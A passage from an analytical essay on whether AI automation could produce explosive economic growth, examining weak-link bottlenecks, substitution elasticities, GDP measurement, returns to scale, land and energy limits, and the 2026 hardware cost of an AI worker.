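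A second scenario assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March draft, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In the May slides, growth reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to the work, dates this to 2040. So even the fast scenario, which includes the research loop, takes well over a decade to become explosive.

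Jones and Tonetti warn in the March draft that their numbers may change, and the automation rate is the most uncertain of them. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry, such as engine assembly or windscreen installation, and to estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. Averaging the answers gave an automated share of 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

Halving the automation rate would lower the estimated gap between machines and people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Automation would then explain only 1.2 points of the 2.3% growth, leaving little for better machines to explain. A gap this small seems implausible given how much machines have improved, so it may reflect the method more than the machines. Still, a calibration this sensitive to the automation rate is a fragile basis for projecting growth fifty years ahead.

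Jones and Tonetti assume, based on introspection, that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year. The elasticity between tasks fell from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March, and Bayesian Investor cites a later draft that uses 0.2. The projections for 2060 have changed less, because Jones and Tonetti refit the model to the same history each time.

Reasonable evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. The measured elasticity between capital and labour is below one, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the capital-labour measure also includes firms replacing workers by giving machines new tasks. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has multiplied. An input that earns a smaller share of income as it becomes far more abundant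 is probably a poor substitute for other inputs.

Bayesian Investor replies that the elasticity no longer matters once the weak links are not human labour. The ceiling does disappear if investment can produce more of every essential input, because no input then stays scarce forever. But the elasticity can still affect how fast the economy grows. In the earlier calculation with AI workers and ordinary capital, investment could produce both inputs, yet an elasticity of 0.5 kept growth below 19% at a saving rate of 20%.

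### Nordhaus's test for growth through capital

The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2015, and again in 2021, whether the economy was approaching a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit. In his analysis, as in Solow's example, capital can drive growth by itself if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%.

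If the economy were approaching a singularity, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising. Nordhaus found some increase in capital's share but no general acceleration in productivity, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which looks like movement in the direction Nordhaus described. But the share of computers has been falling, even though they are the kind of capital most likely to show the effect first. The rise in capital's overall share is also ambiguous evidence, because automation can raise it even when the elasticity between tasks is far below one.

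Meeting Nordhaus's condition also doesn't guarantee explosive growth. With the American figures used earlier and an elasticity of two, each dollar of capital would eventually produce about 2.6 cents a year if people kept investing. At a saving rate of 20%, this would support growth of only 0.5% a year before depreciation, so depreciation would stop growth. To raise that 0.5% to 30%, machines would have to become about 58 times as productive per dollar. Even perfect substitutes would have to become 17.5 times as productive, which is another way to express the gap between the adoption and explosion thresholds.

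An elasticity above one therefore makes growth through capital possible, but the price of machines determines whether it happens. How wages change depends on how far above one the elasticity is. Trammell and Korinek report Nordhaus's observation that if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise rapidly along with output, because when machines are so plentiful, even a slight need for people makes their work valuable.

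The tests can show whether existing machines are driving growth by themselves, and so far the machines are not. The tests are less useful as a warning, because AI that could do all work would change the elasticity, so the elasticity would no longer follow its past trend.

### When machines build only machines

Weak links might also affect some parts of the economy and not others. In the model from Trammell and Korinek mentioned earlier, only consumption still needs people. A share s of the machines builds new machines, and the rest helps people produce consumption, C:

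growth rate of K = s·A − depreciation

C = ((1−s)·K)^α · L^(1−α)

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and α is the weight of machines in producing consumption. If A is 1.3, depreciation is 0.05 and half the machines build machines, then the stock of machines grows at 0.60 a year. That is close to Binder's fastest rate for an American economy with free labour and present plant use. With α = 0.3 and a constant number of workers, consumption grows at 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.18 a year. After ten years there are about 400 times as many machines, but consumption is only six times as high.

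Whether this counts as explosive growth depends on how GDP combines the two. Owners will use machines wherever they earn the most, so a machine must earn the same in either sector. On these numbers, machine-building then makes up about 23% of spending and consumption the other 77%. GDP growth is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by these shares:

0.23 × 0.60 + 0.77 × 0.18 = 0.28

That is about 32% a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth, while consumption grows by 20% a year. So this economy's growth counts as explosive even though people still work in every consumer industry. But the result depends on the Cobb-Douglas form for consumption.

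If the elasticity in consumption is below one, consumption approaches a ceiling as the number of machines grows. Each extra machine adds less to consumption than the last, so the value of a machine falls faster than the number of machines rises. Machine-building's share of spending shrinks towards zero, and GDP growth slows along with consumption growth, although the number of machines may still be growing at 0.60.

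### What GDP would measure

*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) makes a more general argument about the weights in GDP. Real GDP growth is the average of the growth rates of all goods, each weighted by its current share of spending. A good that becomes extremely abundant may also become so cheap that its growth hardly affects the average.

Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on live performances. Machines increase the output of manufactured goods at 0.60 a year, while the number of performances stays the same. At first GDP grows at 0.30 a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, manufactured goods get cheaper so quickly that their share of spending falls, and GDP growth drops to 0.14 after two years and 0.03 after five. After ten years, people have 400 times as many manufactured goods,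 but GDP has only doubled.

GDP isn't obviously wrong in this example, because people value the 400th shirt much less than the first and their spending reflects that. Binder's measure of physical output, by contrast, would show enormous growth.

When new goods slow GDP growth, it is harder to defend the measure as accurate. Suppose the output of every existing good grows by 30% a year, and machines then start to make something that people like much better. People move 90% of their spending to the new good, whose output grows by only 5% a year. GDP growth falls to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. Yet nobody is worse off, since everyone could have kept buying the old goods. GDP growth misses most of the benefit of the new good's arrival, because a good has no weight in GDP until people start to buy it.

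The argument therefore applies even to full automation, and it matters for how explosive growth is defined. Erdil and Besiroglu define it by output as statistical agencies measure it, using practices at least as good as those in rich countries today, which include adding new products to the figures. Under that definition, an economy could become vastly more productive without growing explosively.

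Trammell does not think this is a strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI would much more likely than not eventually push growth above the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained while catching up, and he finds much faster growth plausible. That seems fair, because nothing in the way GDP works makes spending shift towards slow-growing goods, and AI could also make the new goods in rapidly growing quantities.

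### Where the two sides disagree

Jones and Tonetti also work out what happens if machines eventually do every task. Output then becomes proportional to the capital stock, as in the models with constant returns, and growth explodes as machines improve. So they largely agree with Erdil and Besiroglu about the effects of full automation, but disagree about whether it will happen soon and how much growth would rise before it was almost complete.

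The public argument often mixes up these two issues. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the difference between the camps to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to different forecasts of when robots will match people at general physical work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia at night. If robots could do these tasks as well as people, the main reason for slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would disappear.

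Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, accepts that AI will probably match human cognitive abilities within a lifetime but doubts that businesses will adopt it quickly enough. Electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power, and automatic exchanges took nearly a century to replace manual telephone switchboards. Rinehart argues that explosive growth would require frictionless adoption. That claim is too strong, because a hundredfold gain would still average 30% a year if adoption took 15 years. But if adoption took 50 years, as it did for electricity, the average would be about 10%, so slow adoption could prevent explosive growth even if the eventual gain were enormous.

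If AI can do all the work, the most serious version of the weak-links argument concerns work that some customers want a person to do, as Hanson noted. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. Better machines do not remove this weak link, because the customer is paying partly for the human.

How much such work limits growth depends on how readily people would accept more of other things in its place. If it starts at 10% of spending and its supply cannot grow, output could rise at most tenfold with an elasticity of 0.5, but only 1.8-fold with an elasticity of 0.2 (second column of the table above). If everyone who lost a job elsewhere moved into this work, most people would be carers, performers and priests, and both limits would be ten times as high. That would be enough for a decade or more of explosive growth.

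## How far returns may decrease before growth stops being explosive

Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation and Binder's both assume that doubling all the inputs that investment can build exactly doubles output. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist Samuel Hammond objects that this is a knife-edge condition. He argues that if the exponent on these reproducible inputs is even slightly below one, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth returns to normal. He therefore regards explosive growth in such models as a trivial consequence of their assumptions.

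He is right about the long run if technology stays constant. But forecasts of explosive growth cover years or decades, and "eventually" could be a long time. How long depends on how far returns (β) fall short of one, how fast the economy is growing at the start, and what happens to technology in the meantime.

### If technology stands still

Without depreciation, the stock of reproducible inputs grows at s·A·K^(β−1). Each 1% added to the stock therefore lowers its growth rate by (1−β)% of itself, which is only a tenth of a percent if β is 0.9. If the stock starts out growing at g₀, then after t years it grows at

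g₀ / (1 + (1−β)·g₀·t)

and output grows at β times that rate.

Suppose g₀ is 0.6, about the fastest rate Binder finds for an American economy with free labour. The table gives our own calculations of how long output growth would stay above 0.30.

| Returns to reproducible inputs (β) | Years with output growth above 0.30 | Output at the end of those years (start = 1) | Output growth after 30 years |
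|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | about 200,000 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 13 | about 200 | 0.19 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3.4 | 0.08 |

If the threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year (a continuous rate of 0.26), the explosive period would last 39 years with β = 0.95, 18 years with β = 0.9 and 5 years with β = 0.75.

An exponent of 0.9 is well short of the knife edge, yet it allows more than a decade of explosive growth and a 200-fold rise in output. With β = 0.95, something else would almost certainly stop growth before decreasing returns did, since nobody can say much about an economy 200,000 times the size of ours. Hammond's objection is much stronger with β = 0.75. Growth is then explosive for only about three years, although after thirty years it is still more than twice today's rate.

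Depreciation shortens these periods slightly. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year and the stock still starts growing at 0.6, the explosive period with β = 0.9 lasts 11 years instead of 13. Depreciation would also eventually stop growth, but at 5% a year this would happen only after output had risen about 2,200-fold with β = 0.75, or about ten-billion-fold with β = 0.9.

The stock's starting growth rate matters as much as β. If it is 0.4 instead of 0.6, explosive growth lasts 13 years with β = 0.95 and five years with 0.9, and does not occur with 0.75. In Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation, steady growth is exactly at the threshold of 0.30, so any shortfall in returns takes the long-run rate below it. Hammond's criticism therefore works well against that calculation, but less well against the general idea that machines could build more machines very quickly.

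Because the economy's new limit is very far away here, a faster start makes the explosive period longer. Hammond expects a more dramatic acceleration to end sooner because the economy would reach its limit faster, which would be true if the limit were close. However fast the economy starts, output growth cannot stay above 0.30 for longer than β/(0.30·(1−β)) years, which is 30 years with β = 0.9 and 10 years with β = 0.75.

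### If technology improves at an outside rate

Even slow technical progress changes the long-run result. In the model that Trammell and Korinek use, machines can replace people, but production also needs a fixed factor, which they call land:

Y = A · (machines and labour)^β · (land)^(1−β)

With competitive markets, 1−β is also the share of income that goes to landowners. For growth to be steady, the stock of machines must grow at the same rate as output, since investment is a constant share of output. Growth in output is then the growth of technology plus β times the growth of output itself:

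g = g_A + β·g

which gives the steady rate quoted earlier:

g = g_A / (1−β)

The smaller land's share, the more each improvement in technology raises growth, because investment in machines multiplies its effect. With a share of 5%, the multiplier is 20, so technical progress of 1% a year leads to growth of 20% a year, and progress of 1.5% leads to 30%. The multiplier today is only about 1.5, so full automation would raise steady growth about thirteenfold even if technology improved no faster than it does now.

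The next table applies the formula to other shares.

| Land's share of income | Growth with 0.5% progress a year | Growth with 1% progress | Growth with 1.5% progress | Progress needed for growth of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 6% |
| 32% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 9.6% |

Total factor productivity in American private business has grown by 1.2% a year since 1950, according to Jones and Tonetti. If that continued after full automation, steady growth would reach 0.30 only if land's share were 4% or less. (Hanson's economy can grow faster with a much lower β because falling hardware prices add the equivalent of several more points of technical progress.)

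However, growth would approach these rates only slowly. Without depreciation, the gap between actual and steady growth closes at roughly the rate of technical progress. With 1% progress, half the gap would remain after about 70 years. If the land share is also 5%, steady growth is 20% a year, but a stock that starts out growing at 10% would be growing at only 11% after twenty years. One that starts out growing at 60% would be growing at 44% by then, compared with 37.5% if technology stood still.

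The formula is therefore a good answer to the claim that growth must return to normal whenever β is below one, but it is less useful for predicting the first few decades after automation, when the starting growth rate matters much more. That rate depends mostly on saving and the cost of machines.

Hammond doubts that technology improves at a constant percentage rate. He cites work by Thomas Philippon, who finds that total factor productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, which would mean that its percentage growth slowly declines. If technology rises each year by 1.5% of today's level, its growth rate falls to 1.15% after twenty years. With a land share of 5%, the steady rate then falls from 30% to 23%. On this view growth would eventually fade, but again over decades.

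### If output pays for research

A research loop relaxes the requirement on β much further. Erdil and Besiroglu describe research by the equation

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · (research investment)^λ

The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much adding researchers helps. The ratio r = λ/φ gives the returns to research. If research investment grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by r% a year.

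Suppose technology improves by 1%. Once investment has caught up, output is 1/(1−β)% higher, as in the land model. If research gets a constant share of output, research investment is higher by the same percentage, and this eventually leads to a further r/(1−β)% improvement in technology. When that is more than 1%, each round of the loop is bigger than the last. The condition for accelerating growth is therefore

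r + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy, based on a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so growth stops being explosive only when β falls to about 0.68. The threshold is still sharp, but constant returns to reproducible inputs are now well above it.

*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a short proof of a more general condition. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found the proof after Trammell noticed an error in an earlier one. The condition covers economies in which machines do only some of the tasks in production and research, with Cobb-Douglas functions for both. The strength of the feedback loop between technology and capital is how much an improvement in technology expands the capital stock, multiplied by how much additional capital advances technology. If this product exceeds one, output becomes infinite in finite time.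 Depreciation does not change the threshold, because accelerating growth eventually outpaces any constant rate of depreciation.

Hammond doubts the figure of 0.68. In Bloom and colleagues' estimates, research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often just to keep growth constant. The figure of 0.32 already takes this into account, but Hammond expects the returns to fall further, towards zero, as AI researchers multiply without a major technological breakthrough. β would have to be above 0.9 if r fell to 0.1, and above 0.95 if r fell to 0.05.

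The returns could also be higher than 0.32. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu of about 0.6, which corrects for the decline in researchers' average ability as the profession has grown. AI could avoid that decline, since people can copy the best system as many times as they like. If r is 0.6, β would need to be only 0.4.

Technology may also have a maximum rate of improvement, for instance because researchers must run some experiments one after another. Extra research investment would then stop speeding up progress beyond some point. The economy would behave as if technology improved at an exogenous rate, and the land formula would apply again.

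Growth stops fading once β reaches 0.68, but that does not mean it reaches 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu derive how the growth rate rises with output. Their result implies that if doubling research investment doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1, a favourable assumption), a tenfold increase in output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.75 when β is 1, 1.6 when β is 0.95, and only 1.05 when β is 0.7. Even with β at 0.95 and the same λ, an economy that started at 3% growth would have to become about 50,000 times larger before it grew at 30%.

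A research loop with these parameters would not by itself make growth explosive any time soon. But it can keep growth high once cheap AI workers have raised it, and the start of automation could suddenly increase research effort. Both effects depend heavily on the price of AI workers, which also determines whether growth becomes explosive in the models without a loop.

The result also depends on how technology enters production. In the model, A multiplies everything else, so fast growth in machines can make up for slow progress in ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu first try a more general argument that also covers economies where machines and ideas must grow in fixed proportion. With constant returns to machines and labour, that argument requires r to exceed 0.5, but the American estimate is 0.32.

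Progress in one industry may also make research in others more productive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this with a network of research sectors. Growth accelerates without limit if this technological feedback and the feedback from higher output are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. Suppose a 1% improvement in either of two sectors eventually leads to another 0.6% in the same sector and 0.5% in the other. Neither sector could sustain its progress alone, but if both improve by 1%, each improves by another 1.1% in the next round.

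In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Growth is far faster than in the single loop above because software research seems to have much higher returns than research in the economy as a whole. Unlike the argument about machines that build machines, this one depends on research speeding up a great deal, so someone who doubts that it can has no reason to accept the argument.

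Erdil and Besiroglu argue that disappointing returns to research would not rule out explosive growth, since their calculation with cheap AI workers requires no research. They add that growth can be explosive even with diminishing returns. Judging by the first table, this is possible for a limited time if AI workers are cheap enough for growth to start well above 0.30. It is not possible in the long run with the price and saving rate they use.

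### Returns to scale in firms and industries

The replication argument is still the best theoretical reason to expect constant returns (β = 1). Economists have also tried to measure returns to scale directly, mostly by estimating how much a firm's output rises when it uses more labour, capital and materials.

Basu and Fernald (1997) found that a typical American industry has approximately constant returns. Some of their estimates pointed to decreasing returns, but they noted that this would be hard to reconcile with firms' small profits.

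The reason is an accounting identity, which Kariel and Savagar (2024), in *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity*, set out:

average cost / marginal cost = (price / marginal cost) × (1 − profit as a share of revenue)

The left-hand side measures economies of scale, and it is above one when producing more lowers average cost. If a firm had returns to scale of 0.75 and sold at marginal cost, its profits would be 25% of revenue. If it charged more than marginal cost, as many firms do, its profits would be even larger. Few industries are that profitable, so strongly decreasing returns inside firms are unlikely to be common.

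Later research has mostly found returns near one, with considerable variation. The broadest evidence comes from *Returns to scale* (McAdam, Meinen and colleagues, 2024), which used records from more than two million firms in Belgium, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain between 2008 and 2018 to estimate returns for over 370 industries. The estimates averaged 0.98 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.18. About 32% of industries had decreasing returns and 10% had increasing returns.

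Those estimates assume perfect competition. When McAdam and colleagues allowed for firms' power to set prices, the range narrowed to 0.98–1.08, and only 3% of industries still had decreasing returns. Returns tended to be higher in manufacturing, transport and information technology, and lower in hotels, restaurants and professional services. This makes explosive growth somewhat more plausible, because an economy that expanded as fast as possible would consist largely of manufacturing industries such as machinery and metals.

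Kariel and Savagar use data on about 50,000 British firms a year and find increasing returns to scale that have risen over time. But they also list studies that found slightly decreasing returns in American manufacturing, and constant or slightly decreasing returns in British manufacturing in earlier decades. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies*, which uses data on firms in thirteen countries, reports that returns to scale vary a lot within industries and are higher in larger firms.

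Gorodnichenko's *Using Firm Optimization to Evaluate and Estimate Returns to Scale* points out a problem with most of these measurements. Researchers usually observe a firm's revenue but not its prices or quantities, so they estimate how revenue rises with inputs. A firm that doubles its output may have to cut its price to sell it all. Revenue then less than doubles, and the firm appears to have decreasing returns even if its production does not. When McAdam and colleagues corrected for imperfect competition, the lowest estimates rose, as one would expect if this bias were important.

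Decreasing returns inside firms are compatible with constant returns for the whole economy, because investors can start another firm if one grows too large to be efficient. Managers might be scarce today, but AI workers could also manage firms. So it makes sense to treat the firm-level figures as a pessimistic estimate of returns in the economy.

Growth could be explosive even under that estimate. Suppose every firm had returns of 0.98, and existing firms could expand but no new ones could be added. If half of each firm's inputs came from other firms with the same returns, the shortfall would accumulate along the supply chain, and returns for the economy would be about 0.96. A land share of 5% would lower β to about 0.91. If growth started at 0.6 and technology stayed constant, growth would stay above 0.30 for around 16 years, and output would rise about 500-fold in that time.

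Hammond argues that increasing returns in one place need not add up to increasing returns overall, because a city that attracts talented people takes them from somewhere else, and crowding eventually makes further growth harder. In Basu and Fernald's data, estimated returns rise at higher levels of aggregation, but they attribute this to differences between the firms and industries being added together, so it is not good evidence of true increasing returns. However, growth without a research loop doesn't need increasing returns. Hammond's example gives little reason to expect returns well below one, except through crowding, which is another way land could become scarce.

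Hammond also notes that when people move from poor countries to the United States, the gap between their wages and those of Americans immediately shrinks by at least 40%. He concludes that rich countries owe their wealth mainly to technology and institutions. This seems a good reason to expect AI workers to produce less in a country with poor institutions, which means a lower A there. But it is weak evidence about whether a second American factory would produce less than the first.

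Erdil and Besiroglu cite Basu and Fernald and an earlier version of Kariel and Savagar's paper as evidence that returns are well above 0.68. This is a fair reading for returns to all inputs together. But firm-level data cannot show how far fixed factors would push β below one, because a firm can buy more land from someone else, while the world's supply of land is fixed.

### Land, energy and the natural-resource share

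The usual evidence on fixed factors is the natural-resource share of income. Trammell and Korinek, citing Eden and Kuruc (2024), put this share below 5% and add that it is not rising appreciably. If that meant β was at least 0.95, decreasing returns would hardly matter for the first few decades.

But if land is hard to replace, its share rises as the economy grows, and output approaches a ceiling. The table gives our calculations of how quickly this would happen in an economy where land's share starts at 5%, technology is constant, nothing wears out, and the stock of machines initially grows at 0.6.

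| Elasticity between land and other inputs | Years with output growth above 0.30 | Output at the end of those years (start = 1) | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | about 200,000 | none |
| 0.75 | 9 | 56 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.7 |

A 5% share for land is consistent with thirty years of explosive growth or with less than two years of it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a tenfold increase in machines raises land's share from 5% to 34%, so β drops from 0.95 to 0.66. Estimates of β from today's economy would not have predicted this drop.

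Resources' share of income has not been rising, which is some evidence against a low elasticity. World output has grown enormously, and if resources were both fixed and hard to replace, their share should have grown too. But technology also improved, as farmers learned to grow more on each hectare and engineers learned to get more work from each tonne of coal. An economy with constant technology would lack these gains, so the historical record is more reassuring for models in which technology keeps improving.

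The table might also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that all land is already in use. As long as there is spare land or energy of similar quality, people can use more of it by investing, so it behaves much like a reproducible input. β could then stay near one until the spare supply ran low, and fall sharply after that. The size of the spare supply would matter more than the share of income.

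Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold increase. On their figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,100 times as much energy as people use. Trammell and Korinek put that ratio at more than 5,000. An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.30 a year, with no improvement in efficiency, would use up a 67-fold margin in 14 years, a 1,100-fold margin in 23 and a 5,000-fold margin in 28.

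In practice the margins are smaller. Much of the habitable land is farmland or forest that people would want to keep, most sunlight falls on the oceans, and solar panels capture only part of what reaches them. An economy could also run short of particular resources much earlier, although Binder's estimates suggest that poorer ores would slow growth only slightly and that replacing fossil fuels would be a bigger problem. But output can grow without a proportional increase in land, because a taller building uses no more ground and software uses very little.

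Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that resources leave room for output to grow at least a hundredfold, and that this would permit explosive growth if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. Twenty years is slightly too long, since a hundredfold increase over that period averages 26% a year. To average 30%, the increase would have to happen within about 17.5 years. Still, the known physical limits seem far enough away to allow one or two decades of explosive growth, provided people can bring the unused land and energy into production that quickly.

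There may also be bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. To allow for these, Erdil and Besiroglu look at economic history. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the beginning of agriculture, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped rising with income. From this they derive a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up by another factor of 10, though an estimate based on a single case can't be precise. After considering land, energy and capital in detail, they lower the probability and call it "unlikely" (a 10% to 33% chance) that fixed factors would prevent explosive growth. That range seems reasonable if growth starts far above the threshold of 30% a year. If it starts only just above, even a mild shortage of land or energy would bring it below the threshold.

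## What an AI worker costs at 2026 prices

The cost of an AI worker largely determines how far growth starts above the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu get their figure of $15,000 per worker by dividing the computation a human brain performs in a year by the computation a dollar buys.

The first number comes from Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2020 report for Open Philanthropy gives a best guess of 10^15 operations a second for the brain. That is about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. The second number comes from the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that it costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy over three years and runs at 40% of its top speed of 4 × 10^15 operations a second. From this they conclude that hardware provides 2 × 10^18 operations per dollar per year, so

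cost of an AI worker = (3 × 10^22) / (2 × 10^18) = $15,000

The corrections and new estimates below are our own calculations from published prices and specifications.

### A yearly cost where the model needs a purchase price

The units in this calculation are wrong. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^22 operations a year, or 1.5 × 10^23 in three years. Dividing by the $60,000 spent on the chip and its energy gives 2.5 × 10^18 operations per dollar, which is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's number. But a dollar buys that many operations over the chip's three-year life, or a third as many per year.

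A brain's worth of computation costs roughly $15,000 per year. The growth model requires a purchase price instead, because it calculates how many AI workers a given investment adds to the stock. Using Erdil and Besiroglu's inputs, matching the brain takes 0.625 of an H100 (10^15 divided by 1.6 × 10^15), which costs $37,500 at $60,000 per chip.

At $37,500, growth of 30% a year requires a saving rate of 38% instead of 20%. With 20% saving, growth would be 16% a year. Some East Asian countries have saved as much as 38%, but Western countries have not usually come close.

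Half of the $37,500 is for energy, which is much too high. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, according to NVIDIA, so it would use about 18,000 kilowatt-hours over three years of continuous use. American industrial users paid an average of 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2026, according to a government figure reported in Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* At that price, the chip's electricity costs about $1,700, not $30,000.

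But Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of everything around the chip. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts a server with eight H100s at $275,000 and adds about 60% for the building, cooling, power supply and networking, which brings the total to around $425,000, or $53,000 per chip. The overestimated energy bill therefore nearly offsets the omitted server and data-centre costs, and the corrected purchase price is about $34,000.

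### Sparsity and working hours

The chip's top speed also needs correcting. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100, but according to a footnote, the speed is half as high without sparsity. Sparsity means that half of a model's numbers are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Developers can prepare a model this way, but many models aren't, so the lower speed is a safer assumption. That assumption doubles the cost of an AI worker to about $67,000.

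The last correction lowers the cost to about $15,300. A chip can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. The growth model's unit of labor is the work an average employee does in a year, so hardware that matches one brain and runs all year replaces about 4.4 employees. Binder makes this adjustment, but Erdil and Besiroglu do not.

| Correction (each row includes those above it) | Cost of an AI worker | Saving rate needed for growth of 30% | Growth with 20% saving |
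|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu's figure | $15,000 | 20% | 30% |
| Purchase price instead of yearly cost | $37,500 | 38% | 16% |
| Server and data centre instead of the energy bill | $34,000 | 35% | 17% |
| Speed without sparsity | $67,000 | 57% | 11% |
| Work at all hours | $15,300 | 20% | 30% |

The corrections almost exactly cancel, so the original $15,000 is, by luck, a good estimate for an H100. Accepting only some of the corrections gives a very different answer.

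Binder's computing cost of about $3,300 per worker also needs correcting. It already allows for working hours, but it uses the chips' speed with sparsity and assumes they always run at that speed. Without sparsity and at 40% utilization, the cost also comes to about $15,300.

The adjustment for hours is the largest correction, and it assumes that AI workers have useful work to do at any time of day. That seems reasonable for programming or accounting, which they could do overnight or for customers in other time zones, but less so for shop assistants, who have few customers at night. If AI workers had useful work for only 4,000 hours a year, each would cost about $34,000 instead of $15,300.

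### Newer chips

The H100 has hardly become cheaper. Sellers were asking $25,000–35,000 for one in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from Spheron, which rents out chips. But newer hardware now offers much more computation per dollar.

Nvidia's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 chips that share memory, networking and cooling. The research firm Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a rack costs about $9.1 million, according to the journalist 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. The 72 main chips cost $55,000 each, or $4 million in total, and memory and storage cost another $3.2 million. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would hold 3,557 racks. Its land, buildings and electrical equipment would cost $15 billion, which adds $4.2 million per rack.

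The full cost is therefore about $13.3 million per rack. NVIDIA lists a top speed of 1.26 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. (Bernstein uses twice this speed, which in Nvidia's specifications applies to less precise 4-bit operations.) At 40% use, one rack matches about 500 brains at 10^15 operations each. If they work around the clock, it replaces about 2,200 full-time employees:

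cost of an AI worker = $13.3 million / 2,200 ≈ $6,000

At this price, growth of 30% a year requires a saving rate of 11%, and a saving rate of 20% would support growth of 57%. So on the central estimate of how much computation the brain does, the price of hardware on sale in 2026 is below the explosion threshold by a factor of 2.5.

This result doesn't depend much on the exact price of a rack. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, reports a cost of $7.8 million, and Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives prices of up to $8.8 million. Bernstein thinks lower estimates use outdated memory prices. Its own estimate includes an expected rise in the price of the fastest memory, from about $17 to $53 per gigabyte by 2027. With a $7.8 million rack, an AI worker would cost about $5,400.

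The precision of the arithmetic matters more. If 4-bit operations are good enough, the cost falls to about $3,000. Nobody knows how many bits an artificial operation needs to match one of Carlsmith's, so the choice of precision alone could change the cost estimate by a factor of two.

Some of the price is also profit, which uses up none of the economy's resources because shareholders can reinvest it. In Epoch AI's data on chip purchases, one of Google's own chips gave the company nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at the end of 2025, partly because Google's manufacturing partners typically charge lower margins than Nvidia. But the main chips make up only 30% of the full cost of a Vera Rubin rack, so an AI worker would still cost about $4,200 even if Nvidia gave the chips away.

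Electricity is a small expense by comparison. Bernstein puts it at $1.3 billion a year for a one-gigawatt data centre, using a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about $165 a year per AI worker, while labour earns roughly $78,000 per worker in the American economy. Building enough power plants could still take time, but the cost of electricity hardly affects whether AI workers are worth buying.

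For physical work, adding Binder's mass-produced robot body at $7,500 per worker replaced would bring the total cost to $13,500, still just below the explosion threshold. At today's robot prices, the total would be far above it.

### How much computation human work takes

Most of the uncertainty about hardware amounts to a factor of two or three, far less than the uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match the brain. Carlsmith's main method multiplies the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, about 10^13 to 10^15, by the number of operations needed to reproduce each signal's effect, which he puts at 1 to 100. The result ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

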